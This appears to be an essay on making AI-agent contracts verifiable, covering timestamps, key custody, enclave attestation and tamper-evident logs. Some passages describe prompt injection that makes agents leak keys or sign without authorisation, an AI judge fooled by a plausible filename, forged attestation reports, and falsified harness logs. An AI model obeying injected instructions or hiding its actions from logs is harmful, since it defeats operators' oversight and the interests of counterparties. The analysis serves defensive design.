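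A missing receipt doesn't prove dishonesty either. A server might crash after making a payment but before saving the receipt, and an auditor couldn't tell this from someone deliberately hiding the receipt. Dogru therefore requires the software to confirm, before any money moves, that it can save a receipt.

The method is at an early stage. Dogru describes the software as research code written by one person. Three readers ran it and got the same results, but he knows of no independent implementation of the reconciliation.

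Payment records also can't reveal an agreement until someone pays under it. If the labs signed an amendment in June and nobody has paid under it yet, the provider's list will still match the receipts. For amendments, the labs are better off with the rule that only registered ones count. They could reconcile deliveries as well as payments by comparing Lab B's usage reports with Lab A's records of the jobs it ran.

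## Keeping the evidence valid for years

The labs may need their June 2026 records long after the purchase. In England, for example, a company usually has six years to sue for breach of contract. Lab B's signature on the agreement at $2.10 can lose value in that time in several ways:

- Lab B's certificate expires, perhaps after a year. Old signatures don't become false, but the authority that issued the certificate may stop publishing whether Lab B ever withdrew the key.
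- Someone steals Lab B's private key. Nobody can tell the thief's signatures from Lab B's own.
- Someone finds a way to calculate private keys from public keys. They can then sign as Lab B without stealing anything, and the agreement itself contains Lab B's public key.

A signature from before the theft or the breakthrough is still good evidence. Lab A therefore has to prove when the signature existed.

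### Why the signer's own date is not enough

Suppose a thief copies Lab B's key on 3 September 2026. Lab B notices and revokes the key at 09:00 on 5 September, publicly declaring it invalid. On 10 September, the thief uses the key to sign a contract to sell 10,000 GPU-hours at $0.50 each and dates it 12 June. The signature passes verification and the date is earlier than the revocation, so Lab B has to honour the contract if the arbitrator trusts the date in the text. But if the arbitrator rejects every signature under the revoked key, Lab A loses its genuine agreement at $2.10.

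A trusted timestamp separates the two documents. Under the IETF's Time-Stamp Protocol, RFC 3161, Lab A would get one like this:

1. Lab A sends a timestamp authority the hash of the agreement and both signatures. The authority never sees the price.
2. The authority adds the time from its own clock and a serial number, then signs the result.
3. Lab A checks this signed token and files it with the agreement.

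The genuine agreement can have a timestamp token from 12 June, but an honest authority won't give the thief one dated before 10 September. The hash has to cover the signatures as well as the text. Otherwise, the thief could take an old unsigned draft with a genuine timestamp and sign it in September. The token proves only that the signatures existed by its date, and they could be older.

The timestamping authority could still backdate a token for someone it wants to help. Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) proposes two defences. The first links the tokens in a hash chain so that the authority can't insert one later. The second replaces the central authority with a large group, and the document's hash determines which members must sign the time, so the person who wants the timestamp can't choose accomplices.

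A transparency log can also supply the time. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, describes Sello, a protocol in which the services that an agent calls sign receipts and publish them in a log. Sello rejects a receipt if its signer has revoked the key and

*t*<sub>log</sub> ≥ *t*<sub>revoked</sub>

Here *t*<sub>log</sub> is the time at which the log added the receipt, not the date the signer wrote inside it. Figuera presents this rule as new for transparency logs and agent receipts, although RFC 3161 described the same use of timestamps in 2001.

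The rule can accept forged receipts and reject genuine ones. If the thief logs a forged receipt on 4 September, Sello accepts it because Lab B hasn't yet revoked the key. If Lab B's service signs a genuine receipt at 08:59 on 5 September but the log adds it at 09:01, Sello rejects it. Figuera suggests that services send receipts to the log in the background to save time, which makes the second mistake more likely. The labs should wait for the log's confirmation before they treat a deal as complete. They should also record revocations in the log, because otherwise Lab B could cancel a deal it regrets by backdating a false report that its key was stolen.

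### Renewing a timestamp before it fails

A timestamp is itself a signature, so it also becomes less secure over time. The usual solution is the standard RFC 4998, *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007). An archive covers each old timestamp with a newer one while the old one is still secure. It can put many documents in a Merkle tree and timestamp only the root, so two labs that made 1,000 deals a day would need only one timestamp a day.

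There are two ways to renew. *Timestamp renewal* is enough if the authority's certificate will soon expire or its signature scheme looks weak, provided that the hash function is still strong. The archive hashes the old timestamp *T*<sub>1</sub> and gets a new one:

*T*<sub>2</sub> = Timestamp(*H*(*T*<sub>1</sub>))

Nobody has to open the agreement for this. But *T*<sub>1</sub> contains only a hash of the agreement. If the hash function *H* is weakening, someone may soon be able to produce two texts with the same hash, and another signature on top doesn't help. The archive then needs *hash-tree renewal*, in which it hashes the original data *D* again with a stronger function *H*′ and includes the old timestamps:

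*T*<sub>3</sub> = Timestamp(*H*′(*H*′(*D*) ‖ *H*′(*T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>)))

The symbol ‖ means that the archive joins the two hashes end to end. *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*, from the documentation for the Bouncy Castle cryptography library, lists a separate function for each kind of renewal.

Hash-tree renewal is harder because someone must still have the record's exact bytes. If the labs kept the price private by giving an outside service only a hash, the service can't renew the record without those bytes. The labs also have to include in the renewal every document that the agreement refers to by hash, such as the standard terms and each agent's authorisation. Otherwise, Lab B might be able to replace its authorisation with a different document that has the same hash under the old algorithm.

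*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Brandner and Hunter, 2004), an early draft of the standard, requires the archive to renew its timestamps before the algorithms become weak or the certificates become invalid. Suppose an attack on the authority's signature scheme appears in March 2031 and the labs renew in May. In April, Lab B could have forged a timestamp dated June 2026 for an agreement at $2.60. The renewal would cover the forged timestamp as readily as the real one, so it would prove only that the record existed in May 2031. Later renewals could not prove an earlier date, and Lab A would need other evidence, such as an old copy of the hash that an outsider had kept.

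If the labs plan to keep the GPU-hours record for ten years, its history might look like this (the dates after 2026 are examples):

| Date | What happens | What the labs do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2026, 14:05 | The agents sign at $2.10 | Get an outside timestamp within a minute and archive the certificates and their revocation status |
| 5 September 2026 | Lab B revokes its stolen key | Nothing, because the timestamp is older |
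| December 2026 | US agencies warn about cryptography in use | Add a timestamp from an authority that uses a post-quantum signature |
| June 2027 | The labs' certificates expire | Nothing, because the archive shows that they were valid in 2026 |
| Early 2031 | The first authority's certificate has a few months left | Timestamp renewal |
| 2033 | Researchers report progress against the hash function | Hash-tree renewal |
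| June 2036 | The ten years end | Delete the record, unless there is a dispute |

An arbitrator in 2035 would start with the newest timestamp and work backwards. The 2033 timestamp shows that the older ones existed while the old hash function was still safe. The 2031 timestamp shows that the first timestamp existed before its certificate expired. The first timestamp shows that both signatures existed on 12 June 2026, when both labs' certificates were valid.

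### The warnings of 2026

This schedule assumes that people hear about a weakness in time to renew, which became less certain during 2026.

On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. HAWK was a third-round candidate in a NIST competition and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure after about 60 hours of work that cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who guided it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

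The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and the method doesn't apply to other NIST candidates. No deployed system used HAWK, so no existing contract was at risk. Matthew Green noted on his blog, A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, that doubling the key size would in theory repair the scheme, but would remove much of the efficiency that made it attractive. He was more concerned that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, because AI models are good at applying known tools thoroughly.

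On 2 December, NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's published research.

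On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm, but said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. Both are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

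Outsiders have tried to guess which algorithms are weak. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) says he thinks that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". These include Ed25519, which Sello uses for signatures. His main clue is that the NSA tells operators to look for such curves but accepts larger curves and RSA, an older scheme, as stopgaps. This isn't conclusive, because the guidance describes the 256-bit curves as examples of algorithms missing from the NSA's existing approved lists, and may name them only for that reason. Steve Bellovin reads the guidance in a similar way in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), but stresses that outsiders don't know. Cloudflare's chief executive, who said that his company had received a briefing, went further and told organisations to assume that anything using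 RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). He later retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*).

### When the other side may have a secret attack

Suppose Lab A presents the agreement at $2.10 with Lab B's Ed25519 signature. Lab B replies that Lab A forged the signature using an unreleased model that can break Ed25519. Lab B can create some doubt without proving that such an attack exists. Before 2026, an arbitrator could have dismissed this claim as far-fetched. Now two AI companies have confirmed that they know of weaknesses they haven't published.

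The date of the signature doesn't completely settle the matter, because Anthropic and OpenAI said only that they made their discoveries "in recent months" and that they won't publish the exact timelines. An arbitrator therefore can't be sure that a signature from June 2026 is older than the discoveries. The HAWK attack involved a similar delay on a small scale. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about it in June and the public on 28 July, so most cryptographers didn't know about the attack for at least four weeks after it was found.

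Lab B's accusation is also hard to test. Green points out that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. The arbitrator could give Lab A a new key and ask it to forge a signature, but Lab A would have a strong incentive to fail on purpose.

In a $5,000 dispute, the accusation alone shouldn't persuade anyone, because Lab A would be risking the exposure of an extremely valuable secret for so little money. The accusation would be more plausible in a dispute over a $500 million contract. It would also be more plausible if the signature first appeared after the dispute began, since Lab A would then have had both a motive and time to forge it.

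### Making a forgery harder to allege

The labs can prepare for such an accusation by signing every agreement with two unrelated schemes, so that a forger has to break both. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, both NIST standards, are a reasonable pair. ML-DSA depends on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions, which the labs' timestamps and logs depend on anyway. With the largest version of ML-DSA and the most compact version of SLH-DSA, one lab's two signatures on an agreement take up about 12.5 kilobytes. If both labs signed 1,000 deals a day, the signatures would add roughly 9 gigabytes a year.

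The signed text should state that an agreement is valid only with both signatures. If the arbitrator accepted either one, a forger could break the weaker scheme and leave out the other signature, so adding a second scheme would make the agreement less secure.

Cryptographers disagree about whether it is worth combining an old scheme with a new one. In Bernstein and Gardiner's (2024) exchange on a NIST mailing list, *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, Bernstein argued that adding elliptic curves to a post-quantum scheme makes it no more vulnerable to quantum computers. Gardiner replied that the extra complexity would lead to exploitable bugs, for only a few years of benefit. His objection is weaker for archived contracts than for live connections, because an arbitrator has plenty of time and can check each signature with separate software. However, if Valsorda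 is right about Ed25519, combining it with ML-DSA adds little protection over ML-DSA alone.

The NSA's approved list, as Stern (2026) presented it in March, also includes two older hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, but only for signing software and firmware. They would be a poor choice for agents because each signature uses up a one-time key, and a signer that reuses a key may let others forge its signatures. An operator who restored an agent from a backup could easily cause such reuse by accident.

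*Early outside timestamps* help even if the labs have already signed with an older scheme. To fake an agreement timestamped 12 June 2026, a forger would have needed a working attack by that day and a reason to use it before anybody disagreed about the price. The timestamping authority should use a different signature scheme from the labs, because otherwise a forger could fake both the agreement and its date with a single attack. The labs could also put the hash in a transparency log whose witnesses keep copies of old roots. The arbitrator could then check whether several independent witnesses have the same root from June, without relying on any signature scheme.

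Since neither lab can know what attacks the other has discovered, they should renew timestamps on a fixed schedule, perhaps every year, instead of waiting for news of an attack. Starting with a stronger hash function, such as SHA-384 or SHA-512 from the NSA's list, should postpone the more laborious hash-tree renewal.

*Copies from both sides* provide evidence that doesn't depend on mathematics. On 12 June, each lab could log in to the outside archive with its own account and upload the agreement. If Lab B later disputed the price of $2.10, it would have to explain why its account had uploaded that price. To fake the agreement, Lab A would have had to forge the signature and break into Lab B's account on the same day.

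The labs must also be able to change schemes quickly. The "Format" field in the agreement helps, because a new version can require new signatures without affecting old records. But the NSA warns that the algorithms built into some devices are difficult or impossible to update, so a lab that keeps its agents' keys in a security chip might have to replace the chip.

### Losing the decryption key or the files

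Encryption creates a different risk, because the evidence can survive in perfect condition while nobody is able to read it. Sello encrypts every receipt to the agent's owner before publishing it. If the owner loses the private key, all past receipts become permanently unreadable, and Figuera leaves key recovery to future versions. (Losing a signing key is much less serious. Lab B couldn't sign anything new with it, but anyone with the public key could still check the old signatures.)

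The simplest protection against losing the decryption key is to keep a readable copy of each agreement offline. The labs could also split the key into three parts, any two of which can rebuild it, and give one each to Lab A, its law firm and the auditor. No single holder could then read the archive, and the key could still be rebuilt if one part were lost.

The opposite risk is that a competitor could copy the encrypted receipts from the public log today and decrypt them once an attack becomes available. Sello's encryption relies on X25519, which uses one of the curves that Valsorda suspects. Encrypting the receipts again later wouldn't prevent this, because the old versions stay in the log and in the competitor's files. For confidential prices, it is safer to publish only a hash of the agreement combined with random data, and to keep the text in private storage.

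That makes the private copies essential, since a hash in a log is useless if nobody has the text. Suppose each copy has a 2% chance of disappearing each year. Over ten years, the chance of losing a single copy is 18%, and the chance of losing all of three independent copies is about 0.6%. If the labs check the copies every year and replace any that are missing, the chance of losing all three falls to less than 0.01%.

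One closed account or faulty deletion script could remove all three copies if they are with the same cloud company, so Lab A, Lab B and the auditor should each use different storage. Lab A shouldn't count Lab B's copy among its three, since Lab B would benefit from losing it. The yearly check should include decrypting an old agreement and verifying its signatures and timestamps from start to finish, because a missing certificate is easy to replace in 2027, but by 2035 the company that issued it may no longer exist.

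## When the developer holds the agent's signing key

Timestamps and archives can preserve Lab B's signature for years, but they don't show who or what at Lab B made it. An agent's private key is usually stored in a file or a chip on a server that the lab runs. Any employee or program with access to the key can make the same signature as the agent, and an arbitrator can't tell from the signature which of them made it.

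The model produces text such as "accept at $2.10", and ordinary software around it signs with a key the model doesn't contain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the component that chooses an action and the one that holds the credentials may be separate. The signature therefore binds whoever controls the signing software. If a customer runs the agent on its own servers, the signature binds the customer, even though another company developed the model. In the GPU-hours case, each lab both develops and operates its agent, so one company controls everything needed to sign for that agent.

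### What two signatures prove

The value of a countersigned record depends on whether one party could have made both signatures:

| Parties to the record | Who could make both signatures alone? | What the record proves |
|---|---|---|
| Agents of two labs | Neither lab | Each lab's key signed the terms, so each lab can hold the other to them |
| Two agents of one lab | The lab | The lab's keys signed the record, which others can use against the lab |
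| Agents of two customers, with both keys on one platform | The platform | The platform vouches for the deal |
| An agent and its own developer | The developer | The developer's keys signed the record, but the agent may never have seen it |
| Two labs, each with a company key | Neither lab | Each company's key signed the terms, though the signer's authority needs separate proof |

The GPU-hours agreement belongs in the first row. Lab A can't forge Lab B's signature, so it doesn't matter to Lab A whether Lab B's model, a script or a sales manager accepted the price. The record would be weaker evidence for an outsider, such as a regulator who wanted to know whether two agents had negotiated the deal alone, because staff at the two labs could have written it together. Figuera acknowledges a similar limit in Sello, which can't detect a false record if every service an agent calls colludes with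 the agent's operator.

A developer that holds its agent's signing key can forge an exchange with the agent without anyone else's help. Suppose Lab B tries to prove that its agent had no authority to sell below $2.50. It produces an instruction setting that minimum price and the agent's signed acknowledgement, both dated 1 June. Lab B holds its own key and the agent's, so it could have written both documents after the dispute began. An outside timestamp from 1 June would rule out backdating, but it wouldn't show that the agent received the instruction.

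More elaborate protocols don't help if both agents run on the same machine. In *InterSAGE*, two agents normally prove their identities through their kernels, the software that keeps their keys. Each kernel signs a random number of its own and checks the other's signature. If the agents share a machine, they also share a kernel, which then checks its own signatures.

Outsiders can still use these records against the lab that signed them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each company sign a record of what its own agents did, which commits the company to the record's accuracy.

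Two customers of a shared platform are in a worse position because neither controls a signing key. If the platform earns a 1% commission, it could report a fake $21,000 sale between their agents to earn $210. A customer who kept its own key could disprove the sale, because the platform could not make that customer's signature.

Adding more signatures from the same company doesn't help either. InterSnap's two-thirds rule is useful if several companies run the nine peers, because a dishonest company then has to persuade or hack the others. But if Lab B runs all nine, one administrator can have them all sign, so nine signatures prove no more than one. The labs should count companies instead of peers. A company with six of the nine peers can endorse any order alone, and a company with four can block any order, because the remaining five are one short of two-thirds.

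### One key for many copies

Lab B might run 500 copies of its sales agent at once. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes how hard it can be to tell such agents apart. In its imagined example, an AI app offers to speed up a user's internet connection, and the user taps "Yes". The app's agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies, which end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

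Arbel and his co-authors distinguish between thin identity, which links an action to a responsible person, and thick identity, which separates one agent from another. If all 500 copies share a key, a signature provides only thin identity. That is enough to hold Lab B to a price of $2.10, but a shared key creates other problems:

- Two copies can sell the same 10,000 hours to different buyers, and both buyers will have valid signatures.
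- If one copy leaks the key, Lab B has to revoke it for all 500. Every signature without an outside timestamp also becomes suspect.
- Lab B may be unable to find out which copy made a mistake.

Separate keys make these problems easier to manage. When an agent in *InterSAGE* creates a helper, the helper gets a new key pair and a certificate that expires no later than the original agent's. Lab B could revoke one copy without stopping the others, or revoke the original agent and all its helpers together. To prevent double sales, Lab B would still need a shared record of the available hours.

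Lab B can have its software sign with any of the 500 keys, so giving each copy its own key doesn't make the copies independent of Lab B. Separate keys also give Lab B a new excuse, that copy 317 was faulty and didn't represent the company. The master agreement should therefore bind Lab B to anything signed with a key it certifies for its agents.

### How Lab B might disown a real signature

Lab B can also abuse its control of the key in the opposite way, by denying a signature that its agent really made.

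Lab B could claim that someone stole its key. This is plausible because agents often keep private keys in ordinary files or in memory that other programs can read. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, report that OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, lost private keys in less than five minutes in early 2026 because of malicious instructions in an email. Lab A can't disprove a theft from the signature alone, but the surrounding facts may help. Lab B supplied 10,000 hours and sent a bill, so it clearly believed it had a deal. If a thief signed the agreement at $2.10, Lab B should be able to produce the real one at $2.60.

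The developer may claim that someone hijacked its agent. An agent reads emails, websites and messages from other agents, and any of these can contain instructions that change what it does. This is called prompt injection. A hardware keystore, a chip that signs without releasing the key, prevents theft of the key but not hijacking of the agent. As Sambrook and Sovio point out, the chip can't distinguish a request that reflects the operator's wishes from one that an attacker planted in a document.

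In tests on AI models that attackers could manipulate in this way, 18.1% of the attacks obtained an unauthorised signature when there were no extra checks. None succeeded with all the checks in place. The strongest check compares the document's hash with one that the operator registered before the agent read anything. The operator can't register a hash for a document containing a price that is still to be negotiated, so in that case the system asks a person to approve the signature.

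Using a second AI model to judge each request was much less reliable. The judge received the file's name and a few other details, but not its contents. When an attacker substituted a document with a plausible name, such as "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", the judge approved it in all 60 trials. So if two labs let their agents negotiate without human approval, they have to accept some risk of hijacking.

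Who bears that risk should depend on where the malicious instructions came from. If they were in Lab A's messages, Lab A shouldn't benefit from the deal. Lab A can protect itself by signing and archiving everything it sends, so that the arbitrator can read the whole conversation. If the instructions came from a website, Lab B should bear the risk, because it chose to let its agent read that website before signing contracts.

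Lab B might claim that it had already withdrawn the version of its agent that signed the agreement. Suppose it replaced version 3 with version 4 on 10 June, but the agreement of 12 June has version 3's signature. Lab A couldn't have known about the change unless Lab B revoked the old key. *InterSAGE* links each agent's key to a hash of its code, and replacing a key automatically revokes the old one. If Lab B withdrew a version without revoking its key, Lab B should bear the consequences.

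### Making the key-holder liable until revocation

The labs can avoid most of these arguments with a clause in the master agreement that makes each lab liable for anything signed with its listed keys until an outside log records that it has revoked them. The arbitrator would then only need to compare the time of the signature with the time of the logged revocation, and wouldn't have to decide whether a theft or hijacking took place.

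The clause puts the risk on the lab best able to reduce it, because only Lab B can decide where to store its key and which websites its agent may read. UNCITRAL's 2001 Model Law on Electronic Signatures is less strict. A signatory must take reasonable care of its signing key and give notice without undue delay if it knows that someone has compromised the key, and it bears the legal consequences if it fails to do so. A careful company might therefore escape liability for a theft it couldn't have detected, whereas under the clause it would still have to pay.

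Arbel and colleagues go further and propose a new kind of company that AI agents run and people own. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, so it would always be legally traceable to the owners. This would require new legislation, whereas two labs can adopt a liability clause immediately.

The clause could be expensive for Lab B. Suppose a thief copies Lab B's key on 3 September and Lab B revokes it two days later. If the thief uses it to sell an innocent buyer 10,000 hours at $1.50 an hour under the same master agreement, Lab B loses $6,000 compared with selling them at $2.10. A hundred such sales would lose Lab B $600,000, even though each is below the $25,000 limit. The labs could also agree on a daily limit of $100,000. Buyers can't see Lab B's other sales, so the outside log would have to keep a running total and reject further deals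 once the limit is reached.

The clause also needs an exception for bad faith. Lab A shouldn't be able to enforce a deal if it stole the key, planted the malicious instructions or knew that someone else had done either. A very low price might show that a buyer should have been suspicious, but a price of $2.10 wouldn't.

A contract clause can decide who pays for a loss without establishing what happened. This is fine for a $5,000 dispute, but investigators of a serious accident would still need to know whether the agent or an employee had signed the order. The clause also doesn't help with a record between a developer and its own agent, because the developer would only owe money to itself. On a shared platform, the clause could be unfair if it made customers liable for keys that only the platform can protect, so the platform should bear the loss there.

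### Taking the key out of the developer's hands

If a developer wants its own records to convince outsiders, it has to give up some control over signing. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, an advanced electronic signature requires a key that the signatory can, with a high level of confidence, use "under his sole control". A key on Lab B's own well-protected server can qualify if Lab B is the signatory, but not if Lab B claims that the agent is, because Lab B can use the key too. This requirement helps an arbitrator decide whom a signature binds, but it doesn't limit what Lab B can sign.

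*An outside custodian* could keep the key of Lab B's agent and sign only when Lab B's software sends a request. It could enforce the daily limit, record the time of each request and refuse to backdate signatures. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* calls for a similar arrangement, in which an independent service with no stake in whether a conference accepts a paper holds the key that signs the paper's results. Otherwise, the author could sign any results.

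The custodian still depends on what Lab B sends it. If an employee writes a false acceptance and submits it through the agent's account, the custodian will probably sign it. The paper on conferences has a similar weakness, because an author could modify a computer's operating system to feed false readings to the program that monitors the experiment.

*Split keys* prevent the custodian from signing alone. Several parties each hold a share of the key and compute part of the signature, so the complete key never has to exist in one place. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system for running AI models verifiably that divides a key among several servers to keep data confidential. It also considers what happens if a minority of the servers leak their shares.

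The labs would have to choose carefully which shares of the key are needed to sign. Suppose Lab B, a custodian and an auditor each hold one share, and any two can sign. A thief who takes only Lab B's share can't sign anything. But the custodian and the auditor can sign without Lab B, which gives Lab B another way to deny the agreement. Requiring Lab B's share and one of the other two would be better. The custodian and the auditor also need something to check before adding their shares, such as a manager's approval, because if they add them automatically, Lab B can sign whatever it likes.

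*A separate signing layer*, such as *InterSAGE*'s kernel, is cheaper because it runs on the lab's own machines. It prevents a hijacked agent from copying the signing key, although the agent can still request signatures it shouldn't have. *InterSAGE* offers three levels of protection: ordinary file permissions, the operating system's key store and secure hardware. The first two provide little protection against Lab B's administrators. The design assumes that the kernel never signs without authorisation, which Lab A would dispute.

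| Remedy | Hijacked agent copies the key | Hijacked agent requests a bad signature | Developer invents a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside custodian | Prevents it | Helps only if the custodian checks the request | Prevents backdating |
| Split key | Agent gets at most one share | Helps only if the other holders check the request | Requires help from another holder |
| Separate signing layer | Prevents it | Doesn't prevent it by itself | Doesn't prevent it |

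### Secure hardware and its limits

Secure hardware tries to protect the signing software from the computer's own administrators. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that the rest of the system can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used one to test a private AI model on secret questions without revealing either to the other side. Adapted to a signing key, their procedure would look like this:

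1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to derive a private key. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software that it loads.
3. The software creates the agent's signing key inside the enclave.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the software's hashes, the agent's public key and a random number from Lab A. This is remote attestation.
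5. Lab A checks the manufacturer's certificate and the random number, which shows that the report is new. It then compares the hashes with those of software whose source code it has read.

Lab A now has evidence that the key exists only inside software it has inspected. That software could, for example, sign only texts that a particular model produced. Lab B's administrators could switch the enclave off, but they couldn't read the key or replace the software without changing the hashes.

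The inspection is essential. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one chipmaker's version of this technology, notes that attestation shows what code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. A program that signed anything Lab B's staff typed would still pass attestation. Lab A should rebuild the program from its source code and check that the hashes match. It can't do this for the chip's lowest layers, which are secret, so it has to trust the manufacturer for those.

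According to Trask and colleagues, users also have to trust that the company running the computer won't collude with the chip's manufacturer. In their test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran in an Nvidia enclave on Google's own cloud, so Google owned the machine that was supposed to keep the questions secret from Google.

Recent attacks show why it matters who owns the server. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from the secure hardware of Intel and AMD servers, weeks after two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. In a later summary, *Poster*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that someone with physical access to a server can carry out the attack with less than $1,000 of equipment. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

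The researchers took attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines that passed every official check. With those keys, they could sign false reports about what software a machine was running. They also made ordinary computing jobs appear to have the protection of Nvidia's secure hardware. Lab B could use the same kind of attack to fake proof that a signing key was inside an enclave when it was on an employee's laptop. The equipment would cost less than $1,000, compared with the $5,000 in dispute, although Lab B would also need people with the right skills.

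A quick repair is unlikely. Intel has indicated that an update can't fix the problem in its current processors, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as outside what their products promise to prevent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that manufacturers have traded resistance to such attacks for speed. This makes sense for a cloud company's customers, who mainly worry about hackers and dishonest administrators. *C8s* (2026), a design for running programs in enclaves, assumes that the company housing the machines won't attack the hardware but might misuse its control of the software. Lab A can't safely assume that the hardware will be left alone if Lab B houses the machines and wants to win a dispute.

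*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) showed that software alone, without physical access, can extract the root secret from EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. An attacker with this secret can forge an attestation report that shows any version of the processor's firmware, including the newest. An arbitrator should therefore ask which processor produced an attestation and give little weight to attestations from Milan processors.

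The attacks help Lab B much less if it wants to deny a signature. Suppose Lab B claims that someone extracted its agent's key from an enclave in its own data centre. If the attack needs physical access, Lab B has to explain how the attacker got into the building. An attestation from Lab B's own machine is therefore better evidence against Lab B than for it.

The best solution is to put the enclave in someone else's data centre. Sakurai's system lets a company certify the unique identifiers of the chips it owns, so Lab A can check which company manages the machine behind an attestation. The check adds about five milliseconds and rejects reports from chips the company hasn't certified. Intel has a similar system for its own processors. Neither system helps if the certificate names Lab B, because Sakurai assumes that attackers can't physically reach the certifying company's machines, and Lab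 B can reach its own. If the certificate names an independent hosting company, Lab B would have to get that company's help or break in to attack the hardware.

For the GPU-hours deal, a liability clause and a well-protected key are probably enough, because Lab A only needs to hold Lab B to its signature. Independent hosting is more useful when a developer wants outsiders to believe a record of an agreement between its own agents. Even then, the developer chooses the model and what the model reads before it signs.

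## When the developer writes the logs and controls the model

Suppose that every signature is genuine and nobody has misused a key. Lab B still runs the software that writes its agent's log, and it can change the agent itself. In the GPU-hours case, the record could be misleading in several ways:

- The two agents also talked over a second channel that neither lab logged.
- Lab B's agent offered the hours to someone else at $1.95, and its software never wrote this down.
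- The agent had a secret instruction to accept any price, so that Lab B could dispute the bill later.
- After the sale, someone at Lab B edited the agent's memory, and it now reports a price of $2.60.
- Lab B replaced the model, so the one it shows the arbitrator isn't the one that negotiated.

None of this changes the price if both agents signed at $2.10 and only signed terms count under the master agreement. It matters much more if Lab A accuses Lab B of bad faith, or if a regulator suspects the agents of fixing prices.

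### What a developer's own log can prove

In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan set a standard they call agent non-repudiation. After a session, nobody should be able to dispute whether a designated action happened and which agent performed it (existence), what its inputs and outputs were (content), or where it came in the sequence (order). The standard also requires completeness, meaning that no designated action can take effect before its entry is in the log. Telling the agent to log its own actions doesn't satisfy this requirement, because a bug or a dishonest operator could keep an action out of the log.

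Their design uses a hash chain and an outside service:

1. The service signs an opening record that states which kinds of action count. The hash of this record is *ℓ*<sub>0</sub>.
2. Software between the agent and its tools writes an entry *e<sub>j</sub>* before each action goes ahead, and computes *ℓ<sub>j</sub>* = *H*(*e<sub>j</sub>* ‖ *ℓ*<sub>*j*−1</sub>).
3. At the end of the session, the service signs the last hash.

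Because the opening record comes first, Lab B can't decide after a dispute that price offers never counted as actions. But if Lab B runs the logging software on its own machines, it can meet only some of the conditions:

| Condition | Can Lab B's log meet it? |
|---|---|
| Existence | Partly. Lab B can't later deny a logged action, but it could have named the wrong agent |
| Content | Only against later changes. Lab B could have written a false entry in the first place |
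| Order | Only after the service signs. Until then, Lab B can rebuild the chain |
| Completeness | No. Lab B can run the agent without the logging software |

The service could sign the latest hash every minute to leave less time for rebuilding the chain. It should also keep a list of the sessions it has opened, because Lab B might abandon an embarrassing one without closing it. No such change would give an outsider reason to believe the log is complete.

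### Entries that nobody wrote

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that a log alone can't establish that it is complete. Suppose Lab B says that its agent never offered GPU-hours below $2, and the log shows two offers, both above $2. The agent may have made only those two offers, or it may also have made one at $1.95 and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so no method that reads only the log can tell them apart.

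One authentic offer at $1.95 is enough to disprove Lab B's claim. To support the claim, Lab B needs a record that someone else writes and that would have shown any such offer. The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, which favors Lab B.

Most agents have no such second record. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness (the software that passes messages between a model and its tools) wrote the log. They then made one harness falsify its log in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The harness's own hash chain passed verification every time.

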